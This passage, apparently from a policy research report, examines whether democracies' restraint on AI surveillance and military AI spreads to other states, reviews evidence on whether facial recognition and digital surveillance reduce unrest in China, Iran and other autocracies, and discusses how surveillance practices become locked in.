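Six weeks after the ban took effect, Hungary's parliament passed a law against gatherings that depicted homosexuality or transgender identity, which in practice meant Pride marches. The law also let police use automated facial recognition for any petty offence (HVG, 2026, *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő*). Attending a banned march was one such offence, punishable by a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Six civil society organisations said the aim was plainly to frighten people away. Organisers estimated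 that 350,000 to 400,000 people marched in Budapest anyway (Czene, 2026, *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*).

Hungary's new law is weak evidence that governments copy exceptions more readily than rules. None of the European exceptions comes close to covering a petty offence, and the law extended a Hungarian facial recognition law from 2015. Hungary's best defence, which rights groups disputed, was that its police identified people afterwards rather than live. The case mainly shows that a government can approve a rule in Brussels and pass a law that undermines its purpose within months.

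In December 2024 Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill with a ban on real-time biometric identification in public places that closely resembles the European one. The bill's exceptions are wider, and include carrying out arrest warrants and catching people in the act of crimes that carry more than two years in prison. The senators evidently drew on the European rule, so restraint did spread in this case, but in a weaker form.

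In the EU, the ban applies automatically, and governments have to legislate only if they want to use an exception, as Sweden's government has proposed to do. Counting new national laws would therefore make the exceptions seem more popular than they are.

Hungary also changed course after an election, when voters removed Viktor Orbán's government in April 2026. The same month, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the content restrictions that the Pride ban relied on, though the ruling did not concern facial recognition. The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, said that the police could have allowed the 2025 march under the existing rules, and offered to change the law if civil groups thought it necessary (RTL's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026)). Nine days later, the six organisations asked for the law to be changed, including a return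 to the older limits on facial recognition.

Police allowed the June 2026 march while the Pride ban and the facial recognition power were still law. On October 13, parliament voted by 139 to 51 to remove the content restrictions, as Bayer (2026) reported in *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*. That probably leaves the ban with little to apply to. The facial recognition power would need its own repeal because it covers every petty offence. Human rights advocates welcomed the vote but called for a review of other discriminatory provisions from the Orbán years, according to Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026).

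### Military AI

The United States launched a political declaration on the military use of AI in 2023. Governments that endorse it promise to follow international law, have senior officials oversee high-stakes uses, test their systems and keep the ability to switch them off. The declaration is not binding and does not ban any particular weapon. The same year, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also produced statements.

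| Text | Governments in favour | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60, including the United States and China | Russia, Israel |
| American political declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 by late 2024 | Russia, China |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Russia, China |
| REAIM commitments, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | United States, China |

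China accepted the vague 2023 text but not the more specific 2024 one. Israel and Turkey endorsed the American declaration despite Israel's reported use of Lavender and Turkey's cross-border drone strikes. These governments may have joined because the declaration required so little of them.

The drop to 35 in 2026 could mean that other governments followed the United States when it withdrew its support, or that they disliked a more detailed text. Britain, France and Germany signed without the Americans, so some close allies did not follow. In a United Nations General Assembly committee, the United States supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and opposed one in 2025, but more than 150 governments voted in favour both times. Governments give up little by voting for a resolution, though, and most of those in favour are not close to building such weapons.

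States have negotiated over binding rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Before its review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. They wanted a treaty within a year, and more than 100 states favoured a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. On November 21, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, which may not be legally binding.

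Accounts differ on who was to blame. The Guardian emphasized Russia's role, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) named both Russia and the United States. Advocacy groups also accused both, but mainly blamed Russia (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). Under consensus, a single state can block a treaty, so American restraint alone would not have produced one. It would have left Russia more isolated, and might have made it easier for willing states to negotiate elsewhere, as they did over landmines.

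The delay matters if Bode and Huelss are right that armies settle the rules through practice while diplomats talk. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike on their own had already appeared in some conflicts but were not yet in widespread use. By 2028 a ban might require many more armies to give up weapons they already have. Meanwhile, a June 2026 presidential memo pressed US national security agencies to adopt AI faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

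### Export controls tied to human rights

Governments can also restrain their own companies. In 2019 the United States added 28 Chinese organisations, including Hikvision and iFlytek, to its Entity List over repression in Xinjiang, which means American companies need a licence to supply them. In November 2021 the United States added the Israeli spyware companies NSO Group and Candiru. The same year, the EU adopted a rule that lets it require a licence for surveillance technology that is not on any control list, if a buyer may intend to use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. In 2023 about two dozen governments, nearly all of them democracies, backed a voluntary code that commits them to consider human rights when they license such exports.

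One episode suggests that these controls can change conduct. Within weeks of the NSO listing, Israel cut the number of countries approved to buy its cyber tools from 102 to 37, according to Israeli press reports. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Morocco were among those that lost approval. Israel had also faced months of embarrassment over revelations about Pegasus, so the listing may not have been the only cause.

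In the second episode, the United States listed Sandvine, the Canadian filtering company, in February 2024 because Egypt had used its products for censorship. In September Sandvine promised to leave 56 countries that it classed as non-democratic, which it probably would not have done without the listing. The United States took it off the list in October.

In both cases the United States imposed a penalty and offered a way to avoid or end it. This could work without anyone admiring the American example. As with the torture ban, the prospect of a penalty seems to have mattered most.

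Controls have not ended the trade. Geedge, for example, replaced Sandvine in Pakistan. In October 2026, almost five years after the United States listed Candiru, The Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* showed that someone had used targeted advertisements to infect devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera with Candiru's spyware. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) described a spyware market of 435 connected entities in 42 countries, so a company under pressure has many places to move.

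### The case for unilateral restraint

In *Clarifying the Rules for Targeted Killing*, written during the Obama administration, Davis, McNerney and Greenberg argued that countries with armed drones could accept limits on their own strikes to discourage unlawful strikes by others. They criticised the United States for leaving its legal position ambiguous, setting only general conditions for buyers of its drones, and letting norms develop from whatever states did. They suspected officials feared that strict rules for drones would make looser rules for other weapons harder to defend, but they thought a government could explain the difference.

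The argument for restraint depends on how much other governments respond and how much harm they would otherwise do. The harm that a leading state prevents abroad by holding back is roughly:

$$B = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\, h_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that government $i$ adopts a coercive tool if the leading state uses it, $q_i$ is the chance if the leading state refrains, and $h_i$ is the harm government $i$ would do with the tool. If restraint lowers the chance of adoption by 10 percentage points in 40 democracies that would each do one unit of harm, it prevents four units. If it also lowers the chance by one point in 10 repressive governments that would each do 20 units of harm, it prevents two more. If it lowered the chance in those 10 governments by five points instead, it would prevent ten units there, more than in all the democracies together.

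The membership of these agreements therefore weakens the case for restraint, because the governments that respond most to American or European restraint are mostly democracies, which would probably have done less harm with the tools. A small effect on repressive governments could matter more but would be very hard to detect. The formula also leaves out the people the leading state itself would have harmed, and sparing them may be reason enough for restraint even if no other government follows.

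The main objection is that rivals will proceed anyway, so the leading state gives up a capability and gains nothing. It may also lose influence. For years, the United States refused to sell armed drones to most Middle Eastern governments, and several of them, including Jordan and Saudi Arabia, bought Chinese ones. The United States had no say over how these buyers used the drones, and in 2020 it loosened its export rules, partly to compete. In the formula, $q_i$ was no lower than $p_i$, and $h_i$ may have risen if the Chinese contracts came with fewer conditions. The Lowy Institute commentary makes a similar complaint that China is building surveillance systems while Europe writes rules for AI, and that the installed systems may end up setting the norm.

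Restraint on landmines spread widely and lasted for decades, then failed among the states that most feared a rival that had not accepted it. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, more than a dozen governments announced similar moratoria over the next few years, and 122 states signed a treaty banning the weapons in 1997. Russia never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia.

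The objection is strongest for weapons a country needs to defend itself against a rival. It is weaker for domestic policing, because a government can decline to scan protesters' faces without weakening its defenses against other countries. It also applies less to rules about use than to bans on possession. A state that requires an analyst to review each target properly still has its drones, though it may strike fewer targets in a day.

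Supporters of restraint can also reply that it does not have to influence rivals directly. Allies who share intelligence or fight together can make their help conditional on how a partner behaves, as several European governments did over American treatment of prisoners. Suppliers can refuse sales or attach conditions. One company's refusal may achieve little if a competitor will take its place, as the Pentagon expected when it dropped Anthropic. Governments therefore have to coordinate suppliers or penalise those that keep selling.

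Courts can impose such penalties even when a government's commitment is weakening. WhatsApp sued NSO Group in California for hacking its users and won a jury award of about $168 million in May 2025. The judge later cut the damages to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO could not easily ignore the case, because it had used WhatsApp's servers to reach its victims and wanted American customers. American courts have much less leverage over Geedge, which installs its equipment with the cooperation of local network operators.

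## Whether AI makes repression more effective

The case for restraint assumes that a government does more harm once it has a coercive tool, which may not be true if, for example, its opponents learn to avoid surveillance cameras. "More effective" can also mean that a government arrests more of the people it is looking for, faces fewer protests, or stays in power longer, and it may achieve one of these without the others.

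### How AI could help a government repress

Watching a population used to take a lot of people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about one spy for every 66 citizens (cited in Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, 2020). Few dictatorships could build an organisation like that, but many can buy cameras and software and train a small staff to run them.

Surveillance also helps dictators identify their opponents, who hide their views for fear of punishment. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, treats this lack of information as central to authoritarian rule. Some opponents are radicals who would organise a protest, and many more are moderates who might join one. A government that can't tell them apart often does best to keep the moderates content with welfare and public services. If it can find the radicals, arresting them costs less. Xu therefore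 predicted that better surveillance would lead to more arrests and less generous public spending.

Narrow targeting doesn't require sophisticated technology. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office and distributed them to officials in a simple computer program called Maisanta. Earnings then fell by 5% among the voters it identified as opponents, and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

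Software can also warn police earlier. An official in Sichuan told Xu that the system alerted local police when a blacklisted petitioner, someone known for taking complaints to higher authorities, booked a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital. The police then sent officers to stop the journey.

A government that acts before a crowd forms has less need for soldiers willing to shoot at one. Xu suggests that this makes rulers less dependent on their armies and so less exposed to coups. The gain is only partial, because rulers still need people to make the arrests.

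People who think they are being watched may avoid political activity. In experiments in China, Xu (2022) found that both digital surveillance and human informers deterred political participation, and argued that digital surveillance could expand quickly because people find it less intrusive. This deterrent effect may fade, however. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that monitoring makes people follow everyday rules, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and reassess the risk of disobeying.

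### What language models add

Police can use facial recognition to identify who was in a square, and a language model could help them find out what people are saying to each other. If a million people each sent 20 messages a day and an officer could read 2,000 a day, reading them all would take 10,000 officers. Keyword searches already work on that scale, but they miss coded language and flag harmless uses of a banned word. A language model can consider context, connect messages about the same plan and summarise one person's opinions for an officer.

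AI filters remove posts from Chinese social media in real time, according to *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a Peace Research Institute Oslo commentary by Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026). *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, by Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), reports that China also requires companies that offer generative AI to verify users' identities and have people review politically sensitive functions. Identity checks make it easier to trace what someone types into a chatbot. The human review suggests that the authorities don't yet trust the models to handle political topics.

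None of this shows how much language models reduce dissent. The studies that measure arrests or unrest most carefully all cover earlier tools, so the size of the extra effect from language models is still a guess. A model can read only what the government can obtain, and the government can't obtain end-to-end encrypted messages unless the police get into the phone.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

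The best evidence that AI reduces unrest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper matches news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with facial recognition contracts signed by the police and other security agencies in the same prefecture, the level of government below the province.

When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest.

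It is harder to establish whether the purchases then reduced unrest. Agencies buy most where people protest most, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people take to the streets but does not depend on what the police have bought. They combined 18 weather measures with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, and had a statistical procedure pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest. They then checked whether the same unrest-prone weather led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition. In simplified form:

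$$\text{unrest}_{i,t} = \beta_1 A_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 W_{i,t} + \beta_3\, (W_{i,t} \times A_{i,t-1}) + \text{controls}$$

Here $W_{i,t}$ is the unrest predicted from the weather in prefecture $i$, and $A_{i,t-1}$ is its security agencies' stock of facial recognition contracts as of the previous quarter. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect of the weather is $\beta_2 + \beta_3 A$, and the estimates are about 0.92 for $\beta_2$ and −0.23 for $\beta_3$. In a prefecture with an average stock, weather one standard deviation more conducive to unrest raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture whose stock is one standard deviation higher, it raises unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less.

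The reduction was at least half where agencies had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone did not have this effect, which suggests that the software mattered.

To check whether prefectures that buy AI are simply better run, Beraja and colleagues examined facial recognition bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools. They found no significant effect on unrest (−0.04). Past unrest also did not change how a prefecture responded to the weather, so the result does not seem to come from some places having already had their protests.

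These are good checks, but only the weather part of the design resembles an experiment. Prefectures chose how much facial recognition to buy, and those that bought more may also have recruited more informers or put more pressure on known activists. Controlling for police hiring barely changed the result. The main estimate is significant at the 5% level with the full set of controls but falls just short in the simplest version. A rough calculation suggests that the difference between the police estimate and the hospital and school estimate could be due to chance.

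Beraja and colleagues say that AI contributes to China's coercive power, but they don't claim that it is the main reason for the country's political stability.

They also found that police departments hired significantly fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This supports the idea that AI lets a government repress with fewer people. But the technology mostly replaced patrol officers, and a ruler doesn't depend on them to disperse crowds by force.

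### More arrests and less welfare

Xu's 2020 study covers an older system, the Golden Shield, which China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. The first phase linked population databases to identity card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. The second added street cameras, and facial recognition came later. Because the ministry introduced the system in stages, Xu could compare counties that had it with counties that did not yet have it.

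About 40 prefectures had completed the first phase by 2005. Over the next two years, their counties spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security than they otherwise would have. The range comes from two methods that are likely to err in opposite directions. Spending on welfare and agriculture still grew in these counties, but by less than elsewhere:

| County spending after the first phase | Difference from other counties (yuan) |
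|---|---|
| Public security | +29 million |
| Welfare | −31 million |
| Agriculture | −10 million |
| Education | No significant difference |

Xu argues that counties were not just moving money between budgets, because the total shortfall was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending.

In the second phase, 660 pilot counties completed camera networks between 2008 and 2012. Each of them detained about 0.1 more political activists a year than other counties did. The average county detained 0.13 a year, so the rate nearly doubled. Before the cameras arrived, detentions in the last and largest group of pilot counties had followed almost the same trend as elsewhere.

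By 2017 the gap had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, which would mean that surveillance had succeeded, or that dissidents had learned to hide, which would mean that it was losing its effect. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

More arrests show that the police were more active, not that there was less opposition, and Xu did not measure protests. The pilot counties also produced about 5% less grain and 12% less cotton than expected. Xu sees this as a sign that local governments were supporting farmers less, but the pilot counties may instead have been urbanising faster in ways the controls missed. If so, they might also have differed in their politics.

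Security spending rose in Xu's study, while police hiring fell in the study by Beraja and colleagues. Both findings could be right, because a database that produces names gives officers more leads to follow up, while software that monitors streets saves them some work.

### Protest, violence and survival in other autocracies

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright compared autocracies around the world from 2001 to 2017. They combined experts' ratings of six practices, including social media monitoring, internet filtering and shutdowns, into an index of digital repression. Most of these practices don't need AI, and an internet shutdown needs hardly any technology.

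When an autocracy's score rose by one point, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of an anti-government protest the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. The chance of at least one protest in a given year was 58%, so protest remained more likely than not.

When digital repression increased, torture and political killings increased as well, which counts against the hope that governments with better surveillance will have less reason to use violence. Frantz and colleagues think this is because security forces with better information know whom to attack. In Egypt, the government installed spying software on dissidents' phones, and at least 33 opposition figures were reportedly arrested as a result.

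The evidence that digital repression helps autocracies survive is weak. Autocracies that scored one point higher on digital repression were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, a large difference given the average risk of 3.7%. But this result loses statistical significance under other standard methods. When Frantz and colleagues looked at changes within each regime over time, the effect was close to zero. Stable regimes may simply be able to afford more digital repression. There were also only 41 collapses, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

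Newer data could improve on this. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein 2026) extends a separate measure of digital repression to 2024, but that covers only the first two years in which governments could have made much use of large language models.

### Errors, hidden views and foreign suppliers

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that any system that predicts who is dangerous gives rulers a "calibration dilemma". As with the cut-off scores for military targets, a low threshold flags more innocent people, which can cause a backlash, while a high threshold misses real opponents.

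The dilemma is sharpest when real opponents are rare. Suppose there are 1,000 organisers among 10 million adults:

| Threshold | Organisers found | Organisers missed | Others flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (flags 90% of organisers and 1% of everyone else) | 900 | 100 | About 100,000 |
| High (flags 50% of organisers and 0.1% of everyone else) | 500 | 500 | About 10,000 |

The low threshold identifies 400 more organisers than the high one, but it also flags about 90,000 more innocent people, or about 225 for each extra organiser. Choosing the low threshold makes sense only if the government thinks missing one organiser is worse than harassing 225 innocent people.

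Anastasopoulos and Lian say that more data or better engineering won't remove this problem. They are right that some trade-off will remain, but its size can vary greatly. If a better system flagged one innocent person in 100,000, the mistakes would fall to about 100. Police can also check a flagged person more closely before making an arrest. A government that wants everyone to be afraid may accept many mistakes.

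They also expect "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control at sensitive moments and then loosens it abruptly after a backlash. Their example is China's strict Covid policy, which Beijing largely abandoned on December 7, 2022, after protests in many cities. The example fits only loosely, because local officials were enforcing public health rules rather than acting on predictions about who was dangerous, and the economy was also under strain.

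Their argument that incentives can make surveillance data less reliable is more convincing. Beijing judges local officials by how well they keep order, which gives them reason to manipulate the figures. Citizens also adapt to surveillance by wearing masks, using coded language and moving from public posts to private chats. Xu acknowledges that arrests may teach people to hide their views more carefully, and thinks governments try to avoid this by hiding much of their repression.

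Carrozza and colleagues cite the China Dissent Monitor, which reports that public dissent in China has continued to rise despite one of the world's most advanced surveillance systems. People still protest over unpaid wages, seized land and pollution, because censoring a complaint doesn't fix its cause. This is good evidence that surveillance doesn't give the state total control. But it doesn't contradict the finding by Beraja and colleagues, since protests could have risen faster without facial recognition, and Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent.

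Many governments also depend on foreign companies to keep their systems running. Even China used networking hardware from the American company Cisco in its Golden Shield. When Sandvine withdrew from Pakistan, Geedge soon replaced it, so losing a supplier probably interrupts surveillance more often than it ends it.

Cruder tools also have drawbacks. After the 2021 coup, Myanmar's military repeatedly cut off the internet. According to Fulcrum's *When digital repression backfires*, the shutdowns hardened opposition to the junta and pushed its opponents towards encrypted apps and Starlink's satellite internet. A shutdown also leaves the security services with fewer messages to read.

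### Iran in 2026

Surveillance has not prevented unrest in Iran. In the data Frantz and colleagues used, Iran scored well above most other autocracies on digital repression, yet it had protests every year from 2000 to 2017. Monitoring may have kept protests before 2026 smaller, but it did not stop tens of thousands of Iranians from protesting that January over an economic collapse they blamed on the government.

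The crackdown that followed was more successful from the government's point of view. By October, Iran was going through its fiercest repression in decades, according to more than 75 people interviewed for Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026). The authorities had detained thousands of people, and state media broadcast confessions and news of executions. Many Iranians said fear was keeping people off the streets. RFE/RL's *'Afraid To Talk'* also describes greater fear than before the war with the United States and Israel.

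Some of this repression relied on digital traces. Intelligence officers threatened to arrest the mother of Zahra, a 23-year-old living in Istanbul, over Zahra's Instagram posts. But an officer can read a public Instagram account without AI, and the threat worked because the officers could reach her family. Security forces also used older methods. They dragged a 15-year-old out of bed and later showed him blindfolded in a confession video. The rights group HRANA counted at least 2,003 executions in a year, 29% more than the year before, according to Iran International's *Iran executed over 2,000 people in past year, rights group says* (2026). That total covers all executions, not only those of protesters.

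The war makes it harder to say what caused the quiet. It gave the government a reason to treat critics as enemy agents, and people may have stayed at home because of air strikes. The government also imposed internet blackouts, which the UN investigator Mai Sato criticised (Aslani, 2026, *UN Rapporteur Exposes Iran Regime's Escalating Repression, Executions, and Internet Blackouts*). A government that could reliably identify organisers from their messages would have less need to block everyone's internet access.

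The quiet was also incomplete. On September 16, shopkeepers in several western cities closed their businesses to mark the anniversary of Mahsa Amini's death in 2022, despite a heavy security presence (Iran International's *Security forces deploy as shops in western Iran strike* (2026)). Closed shops are easy to identify even without cameras, so the shopkeepers were apparently willing to be seen.

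Iran fits the finding by Frantz and colleagues that digital repression and violence go together. It offers little support for the idea that AI can replace violence, and it can't show how much worse the repression would have been without digital tools.

### What decides the effect

The most important condition is probably whether a government can act on the names it gets. Iran had interrogators, judges and executioners who would do so. China has software, but Carrozza and colleagues think its control still depends heavily on neighbourhood committees and local police stations. Technology alone is a poor predictor of covert repression. Daminov compared 83 non-democratic regimes and notes that some technologically advanced ones seldom use it, while some less advanced ones use it much more.

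The kind of opposition a government faces also matters. Surveillance should work best against movements that depend on a few organisers, because arresting them can stop a protest before it starts. It should work less well when a grievance is so widespread that people act without much organisation, as in China in 2022 and perhaps in Iran in January 2026.

Good records also make a large difference. The Golden Shield connected faces, identity numbers, addresses and travel bookings, and facial recognition had its largest effect in prefectures that had also bought cameras. A government without a reliable population register will often be unable to identify the people its cameras film, which leaves the cameras of little use.

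The other main condition is how much a government suffers for its mistakes. If it has to win elections or answer to courts, harassing thousands of innocent people will hurt it, so it has to set a high threshold for targeting someone and will miss more opponents, but a government that faces no such penalty can set a low threshold.

Carrozza and colleagues expect AI to help newer and weaker autocracies most, because they can buy a ready-made system instead of spending decades building one. This is plausible, and it fits Carter and Carter's finding that filtering and online arrests increased after Huawei projects in autocracies. But the strongest evidence that AI reduces unrest comes from China, which already had the police, records and cameras. If the software depends on these, a government that buys only the software will benefit much less than China did. The difference will shrink if vendors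 can supply most of the rest, as Huawei and Geedge have begun to do by providing engineers and remote management.

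## Whether copied practices could become permanent

When Hungary's parliament removed the content restrictions behind the Pride ban in October 2026, the police kept their power to use facial recognition for petty offences. A practice can easily outlast the reason for it, but lock-in would keep it going for a very long time even against most people's wishes. Lock-in could take three forms:

- **Lock-in of a norm:** nearly everyone expects governments to use the practice, so a government that uses it pays no price.
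- **Lock-in of equipment and institutions:** contracts, databases, agencies and budgets make the practice too costly or awkward to stop.
- **Lock-in of a regime:** nobody can remove the government that relies on the practice.

A practice can become permanent without the government becoming permanent, and the reverse is also possible. A democracy can keep the same licence-plate cameras while changing its government every few years, and a dictator whom nobody can remove could decide to switch the cameras off.

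### How early choices become hard to reverse

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Nobody prefers left or right, but each side becomes more attractive as more drivers choose it. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it. That side need not be the better one, nobody could have predicted the outcome, and paying a few drivers to switch would not change it.

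Economists say an option has increasing returns when it becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Political scientists use the broader term path dependence. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) limits that term to cases where each step in one direction makes further steps in that direction more likely.

Pierson illustrates increasing returns with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from 50% to 67%. If the urn already holds 500 balls of each colour, a red draw raises the chance only from 50% to about 50.05%. Early draws therefore affect the final mixture far more than late ones. But the urn can settle at any mixture of colours, so increasing returns do not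 always lead everyone to the same choice.

Arthur's model shows when they do. Suppose police forces choose between facial recognition system A, which requires a judge's approval for each search, and system B, which does not. Some forces prefer A. They will buy it as long as

$$a + r\,n_A > b + r\,n_B$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are what the two systems would be worth to such a force if nobody else used them, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of forces already using each, and $r$ is the benefit from each additional user. If these forces value A 10 points more than B, and each user adds one point, they will buy A until B leads by 10 users. Once B's lead is larger than that, every force buys B and A gains no more customers, even though half the forces may have preferred it.

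In the model, each buyer chooses a technology once and keeps it, but real police forces replace their equipment and have a chance to switch each time. The difficulty of switching depends on four conditions that Pierson takes from Arthur's work, and surveillance systems meet all four to some degree.

| Condition | Example from surveillance |
|---|---|
| High set-up costs | Nigeria spent about $470 million on its camera systems |
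| Learning by use | Officers and engineers gain skills on one vendor's system |
| Benefits from other users | Geedge shares the VPN servers it finds in one country with customers in others |
| Expectations about what others will choose | Agencies avoid a vendor that they expect to leave the market |

Compatibility can also lock in a practice. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of railways, where a track gauge becomes more useful to each line as more connecting lines adopt it. Similarly, a police database becomes more useful as more agencies store their records in a format it can read. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that buyers' expectations about what later buyers will choose can make lock-in worse.

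Politics has further obstacles to change, according to Pierson. People can't opt out of a law the way a customer can switch to a competitor. Those in power can change the rules to strengthen their own position, and lawmakers often deliberately make institutions hard to undo because they expect their rivals to win office one day. Politicians also tend to avoid changes that hurt them now and help someone else later. For example, a mayor who switches off the cameras may take the blame for the next unsolved murder, while the people the cameras would have misidentified won't know they benefited.

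The economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected that path dependence matters only if people could have chosen a better option, and that in a market investors usually back the better option. Pierson replied that investors cannot patent a good political institution or raise venture capital for it. His reply is convincing for police databases, but it doesn't show that increasing returns explain every old institution. For example, a city may keep its cameras because most residents like them, not because it is locked in.

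Norms on AI repression also differ from the rule of the road. A driver who alone uses the wrong side will crash, but a government loses little by refusing to scan protesters' faces when other governments scan theirs. Even if every government came to regard the practice as normal, each could still stop, though the outside penalty for starting would be gone. Military AI is closer to the driving case, because an army that reviews each target slowly may lose to one that doesn't.

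Governments can sometimes make a whole country abandon an established practice at once. Pierson mentions Britain's switch to metric units, which was fairly easy because it mainly required getting everyone to change together. But no authority can order all states to adopt a new norm.

### What courts, legislatures and cities have reversed

The US National Security Agency began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk after September 11, 2001. Edward Snowden exposed the programme in June 2013. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that it went beyond what the law allowed, and in June Congress passed a law to end it. The collection stopped that November. Under a narrower replacement, phone companies kept the records and the agency requested some of them. The agency gave up the replacement in 2019, after it ran into technical problems.

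The programme was large, secret and well funded, yet it ended within about two and a half years of becoming public. But Congress left much of the agency's other surveillance in place, including its collection of foreigners' messages from American internet companies.

The reversal in Europe was less complete. A 2006 directive required phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications for at least six months. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in April 2014. Three months later Britain passed an emergency law to keep its own requirement in place. The police had built investigations around the records, and the government justified the emergency law by the prospect of losing them.

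Governments can reverse both surveillance practices and the laws that restrict them. In 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other agencies from using facial recognition. Its police were not using the technology at the time, so they had little to give up. Other restrictions did not last. New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020 and allowed it again for some investigations in 2022. Virginia imposed a near-ban on its use by local police in 2021 and replaced it a year later with rules permitting the technology.

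These reversals are evidence against the idea that surveillance equipment is hard to remove once installed, at least over a decade or two. But they all happened where judges could overrule the government or voters could replace it. The restrictions on nongovernmental organisations that Glasius and colleagues followed most closely, mostly in less democratic countries, almost never went away. In such countries, whether a practice becomes permanent often depends on whether a new regime keeps it.

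A state's means of repression sometimes outlast the government that built them. Egypt dissolved its State Security Investigations Service in March 2011, a month after President Hosni Mubarak fell, and immediately created a successor. The army took power in 2013, and repression became harsher than under Mubarak. In East Germany, citizens occupied the Stasi's offices, and the agency did not survive. A united Germany then opened its files to the people it had spied on. The new rulers' need for a secret police seems to have mattered more than how much the old rulers had invested in one.

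### Durable is not permanent

A regime can become much harder to overthrow and still be far from permanent. If its chance of falling is the same every year, $h$, its chance of surviving $t$ years is

$$S(t) = (1-h)^t$$

The table is an illustration rather than a forecast. The half-life is the time by which the regime has a 50% chance of having fallen.

| Yearly chance of falling | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
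|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 17 years | 2% | Practically zero |
| 2% | 34 years | 13% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.0001% | About 693,000 years | 99.99% | 99.9% |

The yearly risk of falling in the top row is close to the 3.7% average that Frantz and colleagues found among autocracies. Halving it would be a larger effect than they estimated for digital repression, and their estimate was shaky. Another 17 years would be a disaster for the people living under the regime. But the regime would still almost certainly fall within a few centuries, so anyone arguing for permanence has to show why the yearly risk would approach zero.

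The spread of repressive tools can make a very long dictatorship likely somewhere without making dictatorship permanent everywhere. For example, if 20 regimes each have a 2% chance of falling each year, and they fall independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one lasts a century and practically no chance that all of them do. But regimes do not fall independently. Several fell together in 1989, and shared technology could also make them survive together.

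Uncertainty about a regime's yearly risk of collapse matters more over longer periods. Suppose there is a 99% chance that AI leaves that risk at 2%, and a 1% chance that AI cuts it to one in a million. The regime would have about a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. Studies of today's cameras and filters provide little evidence about that case, because it depends on AI doing something that no past security service could do.

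### Caplan on stable totalitarianism

The economist Bryan Caplan considered what that might be in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian regimes try to remake people's behaviour and control nearly every part of life, whereas ordinary dictatorships mostly want to stay in power. Caplan's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Totalitarian rule was secure from below. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, even while millions starved, and only military defeat removed Hitler.
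2. It weakened when new leaders no longer wanted it. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping dropped much of Maoism, and Gorbachev's reforms got out of control.
3. Leaders lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off, but it would then fall behind its rivals.
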